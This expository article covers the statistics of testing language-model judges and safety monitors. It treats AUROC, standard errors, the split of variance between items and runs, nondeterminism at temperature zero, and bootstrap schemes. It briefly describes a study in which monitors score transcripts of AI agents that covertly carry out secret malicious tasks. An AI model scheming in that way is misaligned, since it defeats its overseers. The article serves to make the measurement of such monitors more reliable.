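# Bootstrap confidence intervals and sampling variance in evaluations of language-model judges and monitors

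## What a test of a monitor measures, and why the result is uncertain

A language-model judge is a language model prompted to grade or classify text, such as exam answers or documents. A monitor is a judge that reads a transcript of another AI system's behaviour and scores how suspicious or harmful that behaviour looks. Before relying on a monitor, developers test it by having it score transcripts whose correct labels they already know, then calculating a figure such as the share of harmful transcripts it caught. That figure is uncertain because the developers could have collected different transcripts, and because the monitor could have scored the same transcripts differently.

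*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up. The monitors look for scheming, in which an AI agent (a model that acts through commands and other tools) covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The paper defines a monitor as a language model plus a prompt, so changing either makes a new monitor. The monitor reads the agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a whole-number suspicion score from 1 to 10. When the researchers cannot extract a valid score, for instance because the model refused, they record a 5. The test set has 7,500 transcripts, half of them harmful and half benign. The researchers label a transcript benign if the agent had no secret malicious task, and harmful if the agent had one and a program confirmed that it carried the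 task out.

An item is one labelled case, and N is the number of items. A run is one independent scoring of an item by the same model with the same prompt, and k is the number of runs per item. Runs of the same item can produce different scores because a language model normally picks each word at random from a probability distribution, and an early difference in its reasoning can change the final score.

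### From scores to error rates

The developer picks a threshold, and the monitor flags every transcript that scores at or above it. The true positive rate is the share of harmful transcripts that the monitor flags at that threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of benign transcripts that it flags. The table gives invented scores for ten transcripts in two runs.

| Transcript | Label | Run 1 | Run 2 |
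|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 9 | 9 |
| B | harmful | 8 | 8 |
| C | harmful | 8 | 7 |
| D | harmful | 6 | 7 |
| E | harmful | 3 | 3 |
| F | benign | 7 | 6 |
| G | benign | 4 | 5 |
| H | benign | 3 | 3 |
| I | benign | 2 | 1 |
| J | benign | 1 | 2 |

With the threshold at 7, the monitor flags A, B, C and F in the first run, for a true positive rate of 3 in 5 and a false positive rate of 1 in 5. In the second run, D's score rises to 7 and F's drops to 6, so the same monitor on the same transcripts has a true positive rate of 4 in 5 and a false positive rate of 0.

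Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also causes more false alarms. The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. In the first run, the curve reaches a true positive rate of 0.6 with no false alarms and 0.8 at a false positive rate of 0.2. It ends where both rates are 1, because the monitor flags everything.

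The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random benign one, with ties counting one half. The ten transcripts form 25 pairs of one harmful and one benign transcript. In the first run, the harmful transcript scores higher in 21 pairs and one pair ties (E and H), so the AUROC is 21.5/25, or 0.86. The second run gives 0.90. Random scores would give about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

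Much of that area can be irrelevant to a monitor's use. Suppose that 10 transcripts in 100,000 are harmful. A false positive rate of 1% sends about 1,000 harmless transcripts to human reviewers, and a rate of 20% sends about 20,000. Storf and colleagues expect scheming to be rare, so they use a partial AUROC, which is the area over false positive rates from 0 to 0.20, divided by 0.20. A perfect monitor scores 1 and a random one scores 0.1. They call the cut-off pragmatic. They also considered a logarithmic version that gives even more weight to the lowest false positive rates, but decided against it partly because it becomes noisy in small samples.

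In the table, the partial AUROC rises from 0.6 in the first run to 0.8 in the second, while the full AUROC changes by only 0.04. With five benign transcripts, the partial AUROC up to a false positive rate of 0.20 depends only on where the highest-scoring benign transcript, F, ranks among the harmful ones.

The AUROC also depends on which transcripts the developers happened to collect. If they had collected a second transcript like A instead of E, the first run's AUROC would have been 0.96.

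### Standard error, confidence interval, coverage

Suppose a monitor flags 80 of 100 harmful transcripts. Repeating the experiment might give 77, then 84. The standard error is the standard deviation of the result over such repeats. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual estimate for a share p of n independently drawn items, √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.04 here. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of 0.80, from 0.72 to 0.88.

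The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the procedure for computing the interval. Coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which the computed interval contains the quantity being estimated, and a correct 95% interval has 95% coverage.

Miller considers these formulas sufficient for any average over many items, and would resample only when the sampling scheme or the metric is complicated. AUROC compares items in pairs, so it is not a plain average over items. For such metrics, researchers often use the bootstrap. They resample the data with replacement many times, recompute the metric on each resample, and take the interval from the spread of the recomputed values, for example from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile.

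The phrase "repeated the experiment" could mean using the same 100 transcripts or 100 new ones, and the standard error is different in each case.

### Three targets

The target is the quantity that the interval should contain. A test of a monitor can have at least three.

One is the result of this run on these items, which for the first run in the table is an AUROC of 0.86. Anyone can compute it exactly, so it needs no interval.

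Another quantity is the expected result over runs on these items, which is the average the developers would approach if they scored the same transcripts many times. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls this benchmark accuracy when the metric is the share of correct answers.

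The remaining target is the expected result of a run on new items from the same source. Keller and colleagues call this generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark.

Which kind of noise matters for which target follows from a simple decomposition. Miller treats the items as random draws from a large unseen population and writes the score on an item as s = x + e. Here x is the item's own average over all possible runs, and e is the chance deviation of this particular run. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) describes a benchmark in the same two steps: chance first fixes how hard an item is, then chance decides each of the k answers to it. Let μ be the average of x over the whole source. After one run on N items,

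observed average − average of x on these items = average of e

observed average − μ = average of e + (average of x on these items − μ)

The first line is the error against the expected result on these items. It comes only from run-to-run noise and vanishes with enough runs. The second line is the error against the expected result on new items. It contains the same run-to-run noise plus dataset noise, which comes from the chance selection of items, and the variances of the two add. More runs don't reduce dataset noise, because the items stay the same.

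The standard error can depend heavily on whether a test is meant to estimate a monitor's expected result on the tested items or on new ones. Suppose two monitors each flag 80% of harmful transcripts from some source, and each is tested on 100 of them. Monitor P always flags some transcripts and never flags the rest, while monitor Q flags each harmful transcript with probability 0.8. For the expected result on the tested items, the standard error is zero for P and 0.04 for Q. For the expected result on new items, it is 0.04 for both. If the developers run each monitor 25 times on every transcript and average the results, the standard error for new items falls to 0.008 for Q but stays at 0.04 for P.

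Real tasks show milder versions of this contrast. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement that accompanied the work of Keller and colleagues in February 2026, compares two tasks on which a set of language models averaged about 83%. One task consists of word problems about small tables, and the other asks whether a logical argument is valid. The models answered individual table questions more consistently than individual logic questions, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. Readers can therefore learn little from the 83% average about how much of the noise comes from inconsistent answers to the same question and how much comes from differences between questions.

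The conclusion can also depend on which kind of accuracy is estimated. According to NIST, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the interval for generalized accuracy must account for how the items were selected. An interval based on the usual standard error, the standard deviation of the scores divided by √N, is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

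The opposite mistake is to rerun a test several times and report the spread between runs as the total uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) criticises intervals of this kind reported for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark with fewer than 100 tasks. In Wang's counterexample, model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, model B answers 52, and both give the same answers on every run. The spread between runs is therefore zero. But a score of about 50 has a standard deviation of 5 across fresh draws of 100 questions, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence that B is better at questions of this sort.

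### Does a fully labelled collection have sampling error?

Some researchers reject the idea of dataset noise when the test covers every case of interest. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025) make this argument in *LLM4SCREENLIT* about screening abstracts for systematic reviews, a job much like monitoring, in which a judge has to pick the few relevant abstracts out of a large pile. They consider tests on reviews that humans have already completed, so the researcher has the correct decision for every abstract. They argue that these abstracts are the whole population, so the concept of sampling error is "meaningless", the standard error of any metric is zero, and a confidence interval for that review is invalid.

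Survey statistics supports their position, given their target. If a tester checks a random n of the M abstracts in a review to estimate the judge's average result on all M, the ordinary standard error is multiplied by about √(1 − n/M). With 500 out of 4,500 abstracts, this factor is 0.94 and hardly matters. With 4,050 it is 0.32, and with all 4,500 it is zero.

However, the zero applies only to the run the tester has already done. In a second run, the model might include some abstracts that it excluded in the first. Madeyski and colleagues treat this inconsistency as a separate matter and say that measuring it requires prompting the model repeatedly with the same abstract.

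They do not reject intervals in general, either. They ask for them when a test on a random subset decides whether the judge may screen the remaining abstracts. They also consider intervals useful for judging whether one model generally beats another, which they would settle by the variation across several reviews. For the subset, they recommend resampling without replacement and advise against the bootstrap, because abstracts are unlikely to be independent and identically distributed. The worry is fair, but their remedy does not obviously address it, because two related abstracts remain related whether or not the tester puts them back after each draw.

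The reply to the stricter claim is that people test monitors to predict how well they will work on transcripts that nobody has labelled, most of which do not exist yet at the time of the test. If people had already labelled every transcript of interest, they would not need the monitor. Similarly, when a judge is tested on a completed review, humans have already screened the abstracts, so the result is useful mainly as a guide to other reviews. Madeyski and colleagues say the key question of such benchmark studies is how well language models perform at screening, which is not limited to any single review.

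In one of their examples, Llama 3.1 8B found 82 of the 172 relevant articles in a biomedical review, or 48%. This figure is exact for that run on that review. If the 172 articles are treated as independent draws, it also estimates the share the model would find among further relevant articles of the same kind, with a standard error of about 0.04. That standard error is too small for a review on another topic, because estimating how results vary between reviews requires a sample of reviews, and this example has only one.

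Other work on evaluation mostly agrees with the reply. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) says the objective of a language-model benchmark is to learn how well a model should perform on tasks similar to those in the dataset. Wang agrees but makes exceptions for cases where the specific questions matter, such as a driving test whose questions the authorities publish in advance, or a famous open problem in mathematics. There are also exceptions in monitoring. For example, a company that investigates a past incident may label every transcript from the week in question and count how many its monitor missed. Madeyski and colleagues are right about that audit, and an interval for dataset noise would be irrelevant because the company is asking only about that week.

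For a monitor intended for deployment, the target is the expected result on new items from the same source, so the source must be defined. In the test by Storf and colleagues, the source is a procedure in which three agent models run real code in sandboxes across five test environments. The researchers then discard every transcript in which the agent received a malicious task and failed at it, which removes about 49% of the transcripts with such a task. An interval for dataset noise covers new transcripts from this procedure, but not transcripts from a sixth environment or failed attempts.

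## Separating variance between items from variance between runs

An interval for new items must be wide enough to reflect how much the items differ in their average score and how much any one item's score changes from run to run. Developers can estimate both if the monitor scores every item more than once.

### The variance of an average

If each harmful item scores 1 when the monitor flags it and 0 when it doesn't, the true positive rate is the average score. As before, each score is x + e, where x is the item's average over runs (here, the probability that the monitor flags it) and e is the run's chance deviation from that average.

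The between-item variance, B, is the variance of x across the source. The within-item variance, W, is the variance of e on a single item, averaged over the items in the source. By the law of total variance, a single score on a randomly drawn item has variance B + W. There is no covariance term because e averages zero on every item.

Now average k runs of the same item. Its x is the same in every run, so averaging doesn't touch B. The deviations are independent of one another, so their average has variance W/k, and the item's mean score has variance B + W/k. Averaging over N independently drawn items divides this by N:

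variance of the result = (B + W/k) / N

Extra runs shrink only the W/k term, whereas extra items shrink both. With unlimited runs, the variance is still B/N.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance of single scores that lies between items:

ρ = B / (B + W)

In these terms, averaging k runs multiplies the standard error of a single run by √((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k), which never falls below √ρ. The job-search company Indeed derives this factor on its engineering blog and checked it on simulated classifications with a very low intraclass correlation of about 0.025. With five runs, the simulated intervals shrank to 0.47 of their single-run width, as the formula predicted.

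For scores of 0 and 1, B + W always equals r(1 − r), where r is the overall rate. Two monitors with the same true positive rate therefore have the same total, and only its split between B and W can differ.

W is a better measure of consistency than the intraclass correlation, which is easy to misread as one. If a monitor flags every harmful item with probability 0.99, its answers hardly ever change, but B is zero and so is ρ. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) sensibly recommends reporting the intraclass correlation next to accuracy, but it also claims that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the intraclass correlation improves too. That doesn't follow, because when a monitor improves until it catches nearly everything, few differences between items remain and ρ may well fall.

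### A worked example

Suppose a test has 200 harmful transcripts and the monitor's true positive rate is 0.8, with a between-item variance of 0.12 and a within-item variance of 0.04. These add up to the total variance, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the intraclass correlation is 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75.

For example, a source would have these values if the monitor always flagged 72% of its transcripts, never flagged 12%, and flagged each of the other 16% with probability one half. A typical test set of 200 transcripts would then contain 144 that the monitor always flags, 24 that it never flags, and 32 that it flags half the time.

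| Test | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 items, 1 run | √((0.12 + 0.04)/200) | 0.028 |
| 200 items, 5 runs | √((0.12 + 0.008)/200) | 0.025 |
| 200 items, unlimited runs | √(0.12/200) | 0.0245 |
| 400 items, 1 run | √((0.12 + 0.04)/400) | 0.020 |

Five runs take 1,000 calls to the model and cut the standard error by about 10%. Doubling the items takes 400 calls and cuts it by 29%, but the developers also have to find and label 200 more transcripts. The better choice depends on how much those transcripts cost to find and label.

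Suppose the developers rerun the whole test many times and use the spread of the results as their error bar. Only the results for the 32 toss-ups can change between runs, so the spread is √(0.04/200), or 0.014, half the correct standard error for a single run. A nominal 95% interval built this way would contain the true positive rate on new transcripts in only about 67% of experiments. The error grows if the developers average five runs and divide the spread by √5, as they would for five independent experiments. They get 0.006, a quarter of the correct 0.025.

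Pooling all the scores as if each came from a different item also makes the interval too narrow. With five runs, the developers would have 1,000 scores and calculate a standard error of √(0.16/1,000), or 0.013, which is half the correct value. Miller warns against this because several answers to the same question are not independent draws. Mustahsan and colleagues nevertheless print a standard error formula that divides by the number of items times the number of runs. They gave GPT-4o, with web search, 64 attempts at each of the 53 easiest questions in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that use tools, and 22.7% of its answers were correct. The formula would give an interval of about ±1.4 percentage points, but they report ±8.7 points. That is about what the variance of the question means implies, so they evidently did not use the formula to calculate it.

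### Estimating the two variances

The five harmful transcripts in the previous section's table are enough to show the calculation, though far too few for a real estimate. At a threshold of 7, the monitor flagged A, B and C in both runs, D only in the second, and E in neither.

The first step is to estimate W, the within-item variance. Each item's variance is the sum of the squared deviations of its k scores from their mean, divided by k − 1. It is 0.5 for D, which scored 0 and then 1, and zero for the others. The estimate of W is the average over the five items, 0.1. If some items have more runs than others, Mustahsan and colleagues weight each item's variance by its number of runs minus one.

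The next step is to calculate the variance of the item means, this time dividing by N − 1. The means are 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, and their variance is 0.20.

Finally, subtracting W/k from the variance of the item means gives 0.20 − 0.10/2 = 0.15 as the estimate of B. The estimated intraclass correlation is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.10), or 0.6.

The subtraction is necessary because an item's mean over a few runs differs from its true x by chance, so the means vary more than the true values do. The variance of the means is B + W/k on average, as derived above, and reporting it as B counts part of the run-to-run noise as dataset noise.

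The overstatement is worst when runs are few and most of the variance lies within items. Monitor Q from the previous section flags every harmful item with probability 0.8, so its B is zero and its W is 0.16. With two runs per item, however, the variance of the item means is about 0.08. If the developers skipped the subtraction, they would estimate the intraclass correlation at about one third instead of zero. Adding items would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias. Wang measured the error on the differences between two models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with five answers per question. Without the correction, the estimated between-question variance was typically off by about 70%, even in resamples of 2,000 questions.

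Mustahsan and colleagues' results appear to have the same bias. They calculate the between-task variance as the variance of the task means, with nothing subtracted. On the easiest GAIA questions, their intraclass correlation for GPT-4o falls steadily from 0.648 with 2 attempts per question to 0.561 with 64. They explain that estimates from few attempts overstate the variance between questions. They advise running 8 to 16 attempts on structured tasks and at least 32 on complex ones so that the figure settles.

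The missing subtraction accounts for most of this decline. If we start from the 64-attempt figure and leave out the subtraction, we get a predicted value of about 0.64 for 2 attempts. For GPT-5 on the same questions, the prediction is 0.80, and they report 0.797. The predictions are within about 0.01 of their 2-attempt figures for both models on the easy and medium questions, and for GPT-5 on the hardest. They are less accurate for GPT-4o on the hardest level, which has only 26 questions and 6.6% correct answers. With the subtraction, their 2-attempt figure for GPT-4o on the easiest questions would have been about 0.57, already close to the final value, so much of the apparently slow convergence comes from leaving it out.

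Software can introduce a smaller version of the problem. Some statistical functions divide by k instead of k − 1 by default, which halves the estimate of W when there are two runs. Wang's code uses variances of this kind but divides them by k − 1 when subtracting, which gives the same correction.

The estimate of B can also be negative if the items barely differ. When Indeed compared two ways of prompting a small model, Qwen 3 8B, on biology questions, it got a negative estimate and set the intraclass correlation to zero. A negative estimate usually means B is too small to distinguish from zero with the available data.

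The variance of the item means estimates B + W/k, so the developers can divide it by N and take the square root to get the standard error of their existing result. They don't need separate estimates of B and W for this, but they do need them to predict how the standard error would change with more runs or more items.

### Which scores to decompose

B and W depend on which score is used, so developers should estimate them for the quantity they report. For the same five transcripts, the intraclass correlation is 0.96 for the raw suspicion scores and 0.6 for the flags. D's score rose by one point between the runs, which is small compared with the differences between transcripts, but it crossed the threshold and changed D's flag.

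Developers should also keep harmful and benign items apart. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) calculates an intraclass correlation for agent configurations, using a bias-corrected between-group term. It points out that pooling raw scores from several tasks would inflate the correlation by counting differences between the tasks' averages as differences between configurations. Pooling harmful and benign items similarly inflates a monitor's intraclass correlation. If the monitor flags 80% of harmful transcripts and 5% of benign ones, most of the pooled between-item variance comes from the gap between these rates. But the gap adds no dataset noise when the developers decide in advance how many transcripts of each kind to use.

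### Why one run is not enough

With k = 1, each item has only one score, so the variance across items estimates the sum B + W, and W can't be estimated separately. On 100 harmful items, monitor Q and its perfectly consistent counterpart P would both produce about 80 ones and 20 zeros, so the two monitors can't be told apart from these scores. The standard error for new items is still valid, but the developers can't tell whether more runs would reduce it.

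Miller notes a way round this for models that answer in a single token (a word or piece of a word) without reasoning first. A tester can read the probability of each possible answer directly. For a monitor that replies only "yes" or "no", the probability of "yes" is the item's x. The variance of these probabilities across items estimates B, and the average of x(1 − x) estimates W. Using the probabilities as scores also removes run-to-run noise. The method does not work for a monitor that writes out its reasoning, like those of Storf and colleagues, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning it happened to write.

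### Whole-run averages are a poor measure of run-to-run noise

A tester who has run the whole test several times could also estimate run-to-run noise from the variance of the run averages. In theory this variance equals W/N, so it should agree with the item-level estimate, but the estimate from run averages is very imprecise when there are few runs.

Wang compares two ways to estimate the variance of a run's average. He simulated 10,000 tests, each with 100 items and five runs, in which every score was a fair coin flip. The first method takes the variance of the five run averages. The second calculates each item's variance across the five runs, averages these variances over the 100 items, and divides by 100. Both methods are right on average, but the first method's estimates had about 500 times the variance of the second's.

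The item-level method is more precise because it collects a little information from each of 100 items, while the variance of the run averages is calculated from only five numbers, however many items there are. The true standard deviation of a run's average in this simulation is 0.05. An estimate based on five run averages can easily fall between 0.017 and 0.083, whereas the item-level estimate nearly always falls between 0.048 and 0.052.

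Fair coin flips are a favourable case for the item-level method because every item contributes. In the worked example, only the 32 toss-ups among the 200 transcripts contribute, and the ratio would be about 160. This is still a large advantage and requires no extra calls, provided the developers keep every item's score in every run, not just the totals. With five reruns, the estimate of the 0.014 spread in that example could be as low as 0.005 or as high as 0.024. An error bar based on that estimate would usually be too narrow, by an unpredictable amount.

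### Temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

Many testers set the temperature to zero, hoping to eliminate run-to-run noise. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the model always picks the most probable token. In principle, the same prompt then always produces the same text.

Even when a language model always picks the most probable token, repeated runs on the same input often give different outputs because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a change in the order of additions can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the text then continues from a different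 token.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the changes in the order of additions to batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the number of requests in a batch depends on how busy the server is. The software splits up the additions differently for different batch sizes. It would produce the same answers given the same batch, but a user can't control who else is sending requests.

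The AI company's researchers asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, using the same request at temperature zero. They received 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the relevant routines with versions that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, such routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the serving software SGLang adopted the approach.

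Near-ties are rare. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's preferred next token at 32,640 positions when it processed texts alone and in batches of 32. The preference changed at 62 positions (0.19%), all of them among the 4.3% of positions where the two leading tokens were closest. But rare changes add up over a long text. When models generated solutions to school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the solutions differed at some point between the two batch sizes.

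Changes between runs matter for a monitor only if they affect the final score, and many don't. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier retest studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% at temperature one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares 11 essay-scoring judges at temperatures 0 and 0.7. Sampling at the higher temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeated scores, depending on the judge. One judge was fully consistent at temperature zero, but some others kept more than half of their variance.

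This residual variation also fits the formula less well than ordinary sampling does, because it isn't random in the same sense. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty processed a text alone a second time, the result did not change. In one experiment, batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical results, and at a text length of 512 tokens batching had no effect. A developer who reruns a test on a quiet private server may therefore find W to be zero, then see scores vary when the monitor works on a busy one. Services that route requests between several providers add another source of variation. Indeed used one at temperature zero and counts differences between providers as part of its run-to-run noise.

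Even where setting the temperature to zero removes the variance between runs, it may not reduce the total variance. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature one, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always answers correctly on questions where that probability was above one half and incorrectly on the others, so B rises to 1/4 and W falls to zero. The variance of a single run is 1/4 in both cases. Averaging many runs could reduce it to 1/12 at temperature one but has no effect at temperature zero.

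Lowering the temperature can also change the expected score. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the expected score rises from 2/3 to 3/4. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the tester wants to know how the model performs at the lower temperature. A monitor that will run at temperature zero in deployment should be tested at that temperature.

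### Shared seeds and caches

The derivation assumed that chance acts afresh on every score. Two common conveniences can violate this.

A response cache returns the stored answer when the same request arrives again, so all k runs of an item are copies of one run and the estimate of W is zero. In the worked example, the developers would estimate B at 0.16 and the intraclass correlation at 1, and conclude that further runs are pointless. Their standard error would still be about right if they calculated it from the item means, because 0.16/200 is the correct variance for a single run, which is all they have.

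Reusing a random seed for every run of an item can have the same effect. A seed is the number software starts from when generating random choices, so the same seed can reproduce the same answer. Wang found predictions from Llama models that were more deterministic than they should have been, with correspondingly higher dataset noise, and suspected faulty settings.

Sharing a seed between different items is more dangerous. Suppose the developers use seed 1 for every item in the first run and seed 2 for every item in the second, and the monitor answers with a single token. The same random number may then decide all 32 toss-ups, so the monitor flags all of them or none. Its measured true positive rate would jump between 0.88 and 0.72 from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.08 instead of 0.014. A standard error calculated from the items of one run would stay near 0.03, because the calculation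 treats the items' deviations as independent. A monitor that reasons at length is probably less exposed, since the same random numbers select among different words in each transcript, but giving every call its own seed avoids the problem.

Other events can affect many items in the same run, such as an unannounced update to the model or an outage that leaves many answers unreadable. Whole-run averages can help reveal these events. If the chance deviations are independent across items, the run averages should have a standard deviation of about √(W/N). With five runs, a standard deviation of 0.02 where the developers expected 0.014 means little, but one of 0.08 would show that something in each run had moved many scores together.

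## Resampling items that were scored several times

When a monitor has scored every item several times, developers who use the bootstrap have to choose whether to resample the items, the runs, or both. Some choices that look cautious make the interval far too wide, and one produces an interval that excludes the value it is meant to estimate.

### The algorithm

For N items with k runs each, the procedure is:

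1. Draw N items at random from the N tested items, with replacement, so that some items come up more than once and others not at all.
2. Each time an item comes up, take all k of its scores.
3. Calculate the metric on these N × k scores in the same way as on the real data.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

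This is a cluster bootstrap, because the k scores of an item stay together as a cluster.

Of the five harmful transcripts from the first section, the monitor flagged A, B and C in both runs at a threshold of 7, D in one of two, and E in neither, so the estimated true positive rate is 0.7. One resample might contain B once, D twice and E twice, which gives 0.4. Another might contain A twice and B, C and D once each, which gives 0.9.

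This procedure accounts for run-to-run noise even though an item keeps the same k scores every time it is drawn, because those scores already contain the noise. The item means have variance B + W/k, where B is the between-item variance and W is the within-item variance. The resampled results therefore have a variance of about (B + W/k)/N, where N is the number of items, which is correct for new items.

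The bootstrap variance is slightly low because the resamples vary around the average of the tested items rather than the true average. It is low by a factor of (N − 1)/N, which is 0.8 for five items and 0.995 for 200.

### Five schemes in a simulation

In July 2026, engineers at Indeed compared the cluster bootstrap with four alternatives in the simulation mentioned in the previous section. A simulated judge assigns one of four labels to each item, and the target is the expected accuracy of a single run on new items, which is 0.70. The engineers ran 2,000 trials, each time generating new items and answers, computing a 95% interval from 5,000 resamples, and checking whether it contained 0.70. With 2,000 trials, measured coverage has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so coverage between 94% and 96% is compatible with a correct method.

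The results below are for 200 items. The judge scored each item five times, except in the first row.

| Scheme | What one resample contains | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run per item | 200 drawn items with their only score | 96.0% | 0.1266 |
| Cluster | 200 drawn items with all five scores | 95.2% | 0.0592 |
| Hierarchical | 200 drawn items, then five scores drawn with replacement from each item's five | 98.9% | 0.0776 |
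| Single draw | 200 drawn items with one randomly chosen score each | 100.0% | 0.1267 |
| Majority vote | 200 drawn items with their most frequent label | 0.0% | 0.0893 |

The variance formula explains these numbers. Indeed's table of error rates implies a between-item variance of about 0.005 and a within-item variance of about 0.205. With one run per item, the standard error is √(0.21/200), so a 95% interval should be 0.127 wide. With five runs per item, the within-item part shrinks to 0.041 and the predicted width to 0.060. The one-run bootstrap and the cluster bootstrap both match their predicted widths and have correct coverage.

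The single-draw scheme, in which each resample contains one score per item, produces an interval about 2.1 times too wide, which contains the target practically every time. The developers' estimate averages all five runs, but each resample has the spread of an estimate from one run, so the interval is as wide as if they had run the monitor only once. The scheme can seem appropriate because the monitor will score each transcript once in deployment, but this reasoning confuses the randomness of the deployed monitor with the precision of the estimate.

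Majority voting fails because it measures the accuracy of several runs combined, not the accuracy of a single run. Suppose there are only two labels and a single run is right with probability 0.7 on every item. The majority of three runs is then right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.784, and the majority of five with probability 0.837. In Indeed's simulation, the wrong answers are split among three labels, which makes the correct label more likely to win, and the width of the interval implies an accuracy of about 0.88. An interval of 0.84 to 0.92 is reasonable for the five-run vote, but it does not contain the single-run accuracy of 0.70. With two runs per item, coverage was 95.3%, because breaking ties at random gives a vote of two the same accuracy as a single run.

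A developer who plans to deploy a majority vote of five runs should score that vote. Each vote then counts as one run, so measuring run-to-run noise takes several votes per item. Developers can make the opposite mistake with suspicion scores, by averaging an item's scores before they apply the threshold. Transcript D scored 6 and 7, which averages 6.5 and falls below the threshold of 7, even though one of the two runs flagged it. If a monitor will run once per transcript, the developer has to apply the threshold to each score and then average the results.

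### Why resampling the runs as well counts noise twice

The hierarchical bootstrap, the most appealing alternative, is inaccurate even though it seems to account for both sources of noise. It draws items to represent dataset noise and runs to represent run-to-run noise. A short calculation gives the size of its error.

Take one item, and let S be the sum of the squared deviations of its k scores from their mean. A score drawn at random from the k has variance S/k, and the average of k such draws has variance S/k². Since S averages (k − 1)W over the items, redrawing the runs adds W(k − 1)/k² per item. The variances per item, before dividing by N, are therefore:

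cluster: B + W/k

hierarchical: B + W/k + W(k − 1)/k²

Transcript D, whose flags were 0 and 1, provides a check on the formula. Redrawing two runs from these flags gives a mean of 0, ½ or 1 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so the variance of the mean is 0.125. The formula gives the same result when D's sample variance, 0.5, is multiplied by (2 − 1)/2², or ¼.

The W/k term already contains all the run-to-run noise in the estimate, so the added term counts most of it again. In Indeed's simulation, the per-item variance is 0.046 for the cluster scheme and 0.079 for the hierarchical one. The hierarchical interval should then be √(0.079/0.046), or 1.31, times as wide, which matches the reported widths of 0.0776 (hierarchical) and 0.0592 (cluster). An interval 1.31 times too wide extends 2.56 standard errors to either side and should cover the target 99.0% of the time, close to the 98.9% that Indeed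 measured.

These gaps are large because the simulated items barely differ. All items with the same correct label are equally hard, and the intraclass correlation is only 0.025. In the previous section's worked example, with B at 0.12 and W at 0.04, the hierarchical interval for five runs would be 2.5% too wide and the single-draw interval 12% too wide, giving coverages of about 95.5% and 97%. The excess variance of both schemes is proportional to one minus the intraclass correlation, so it vanishes when the runs of an item always agree.

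The bias of majority voting also shrinks when fewer items are in doubt. In the worked example, the bias is zero because the monitor flags the doubtful transcripts exactly half the time. If the monitor flagged them with probability 0.7, the true positive rate would be 0.832 for a single run and 0.854 for a vote of five.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) does not treat the hierarchical bootstrap's wider intervals as a fault. It considers classifiers tested on several texts by each of many people, and calls the hierarchical bootstrap more conservative because it reflects chance in both the people and their texts. But the cluster bootstrap also reflects both, because each person's average already depends on which texts that person happened to write. A 2007 study by the statisticians Field and Welsh, which Indeed cites, found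 "excess variation" in the hierarchical bootstrap. It also found that the cluster bootstrap underestimated variance, but with far fewer clusters than Indeed's 200 items.

The choice between the hierarchical and cluster bootstrap hardly matters when each item has very many runs. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. In one dataset, the model diagnoses thyroid disease and a judge records whether each piece of reasoning used the patient's sex. The paper uses a hierarchical bootstrap, which counts run-to-run noise twice, but its estimates rest on 1,000 samples of reasoning per item in each condition. With that many samples the noise is already small, so the double counting makes little difference. At two to five runs per item, which is what most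 testers can afford, the cluster bootstrap is the better default.

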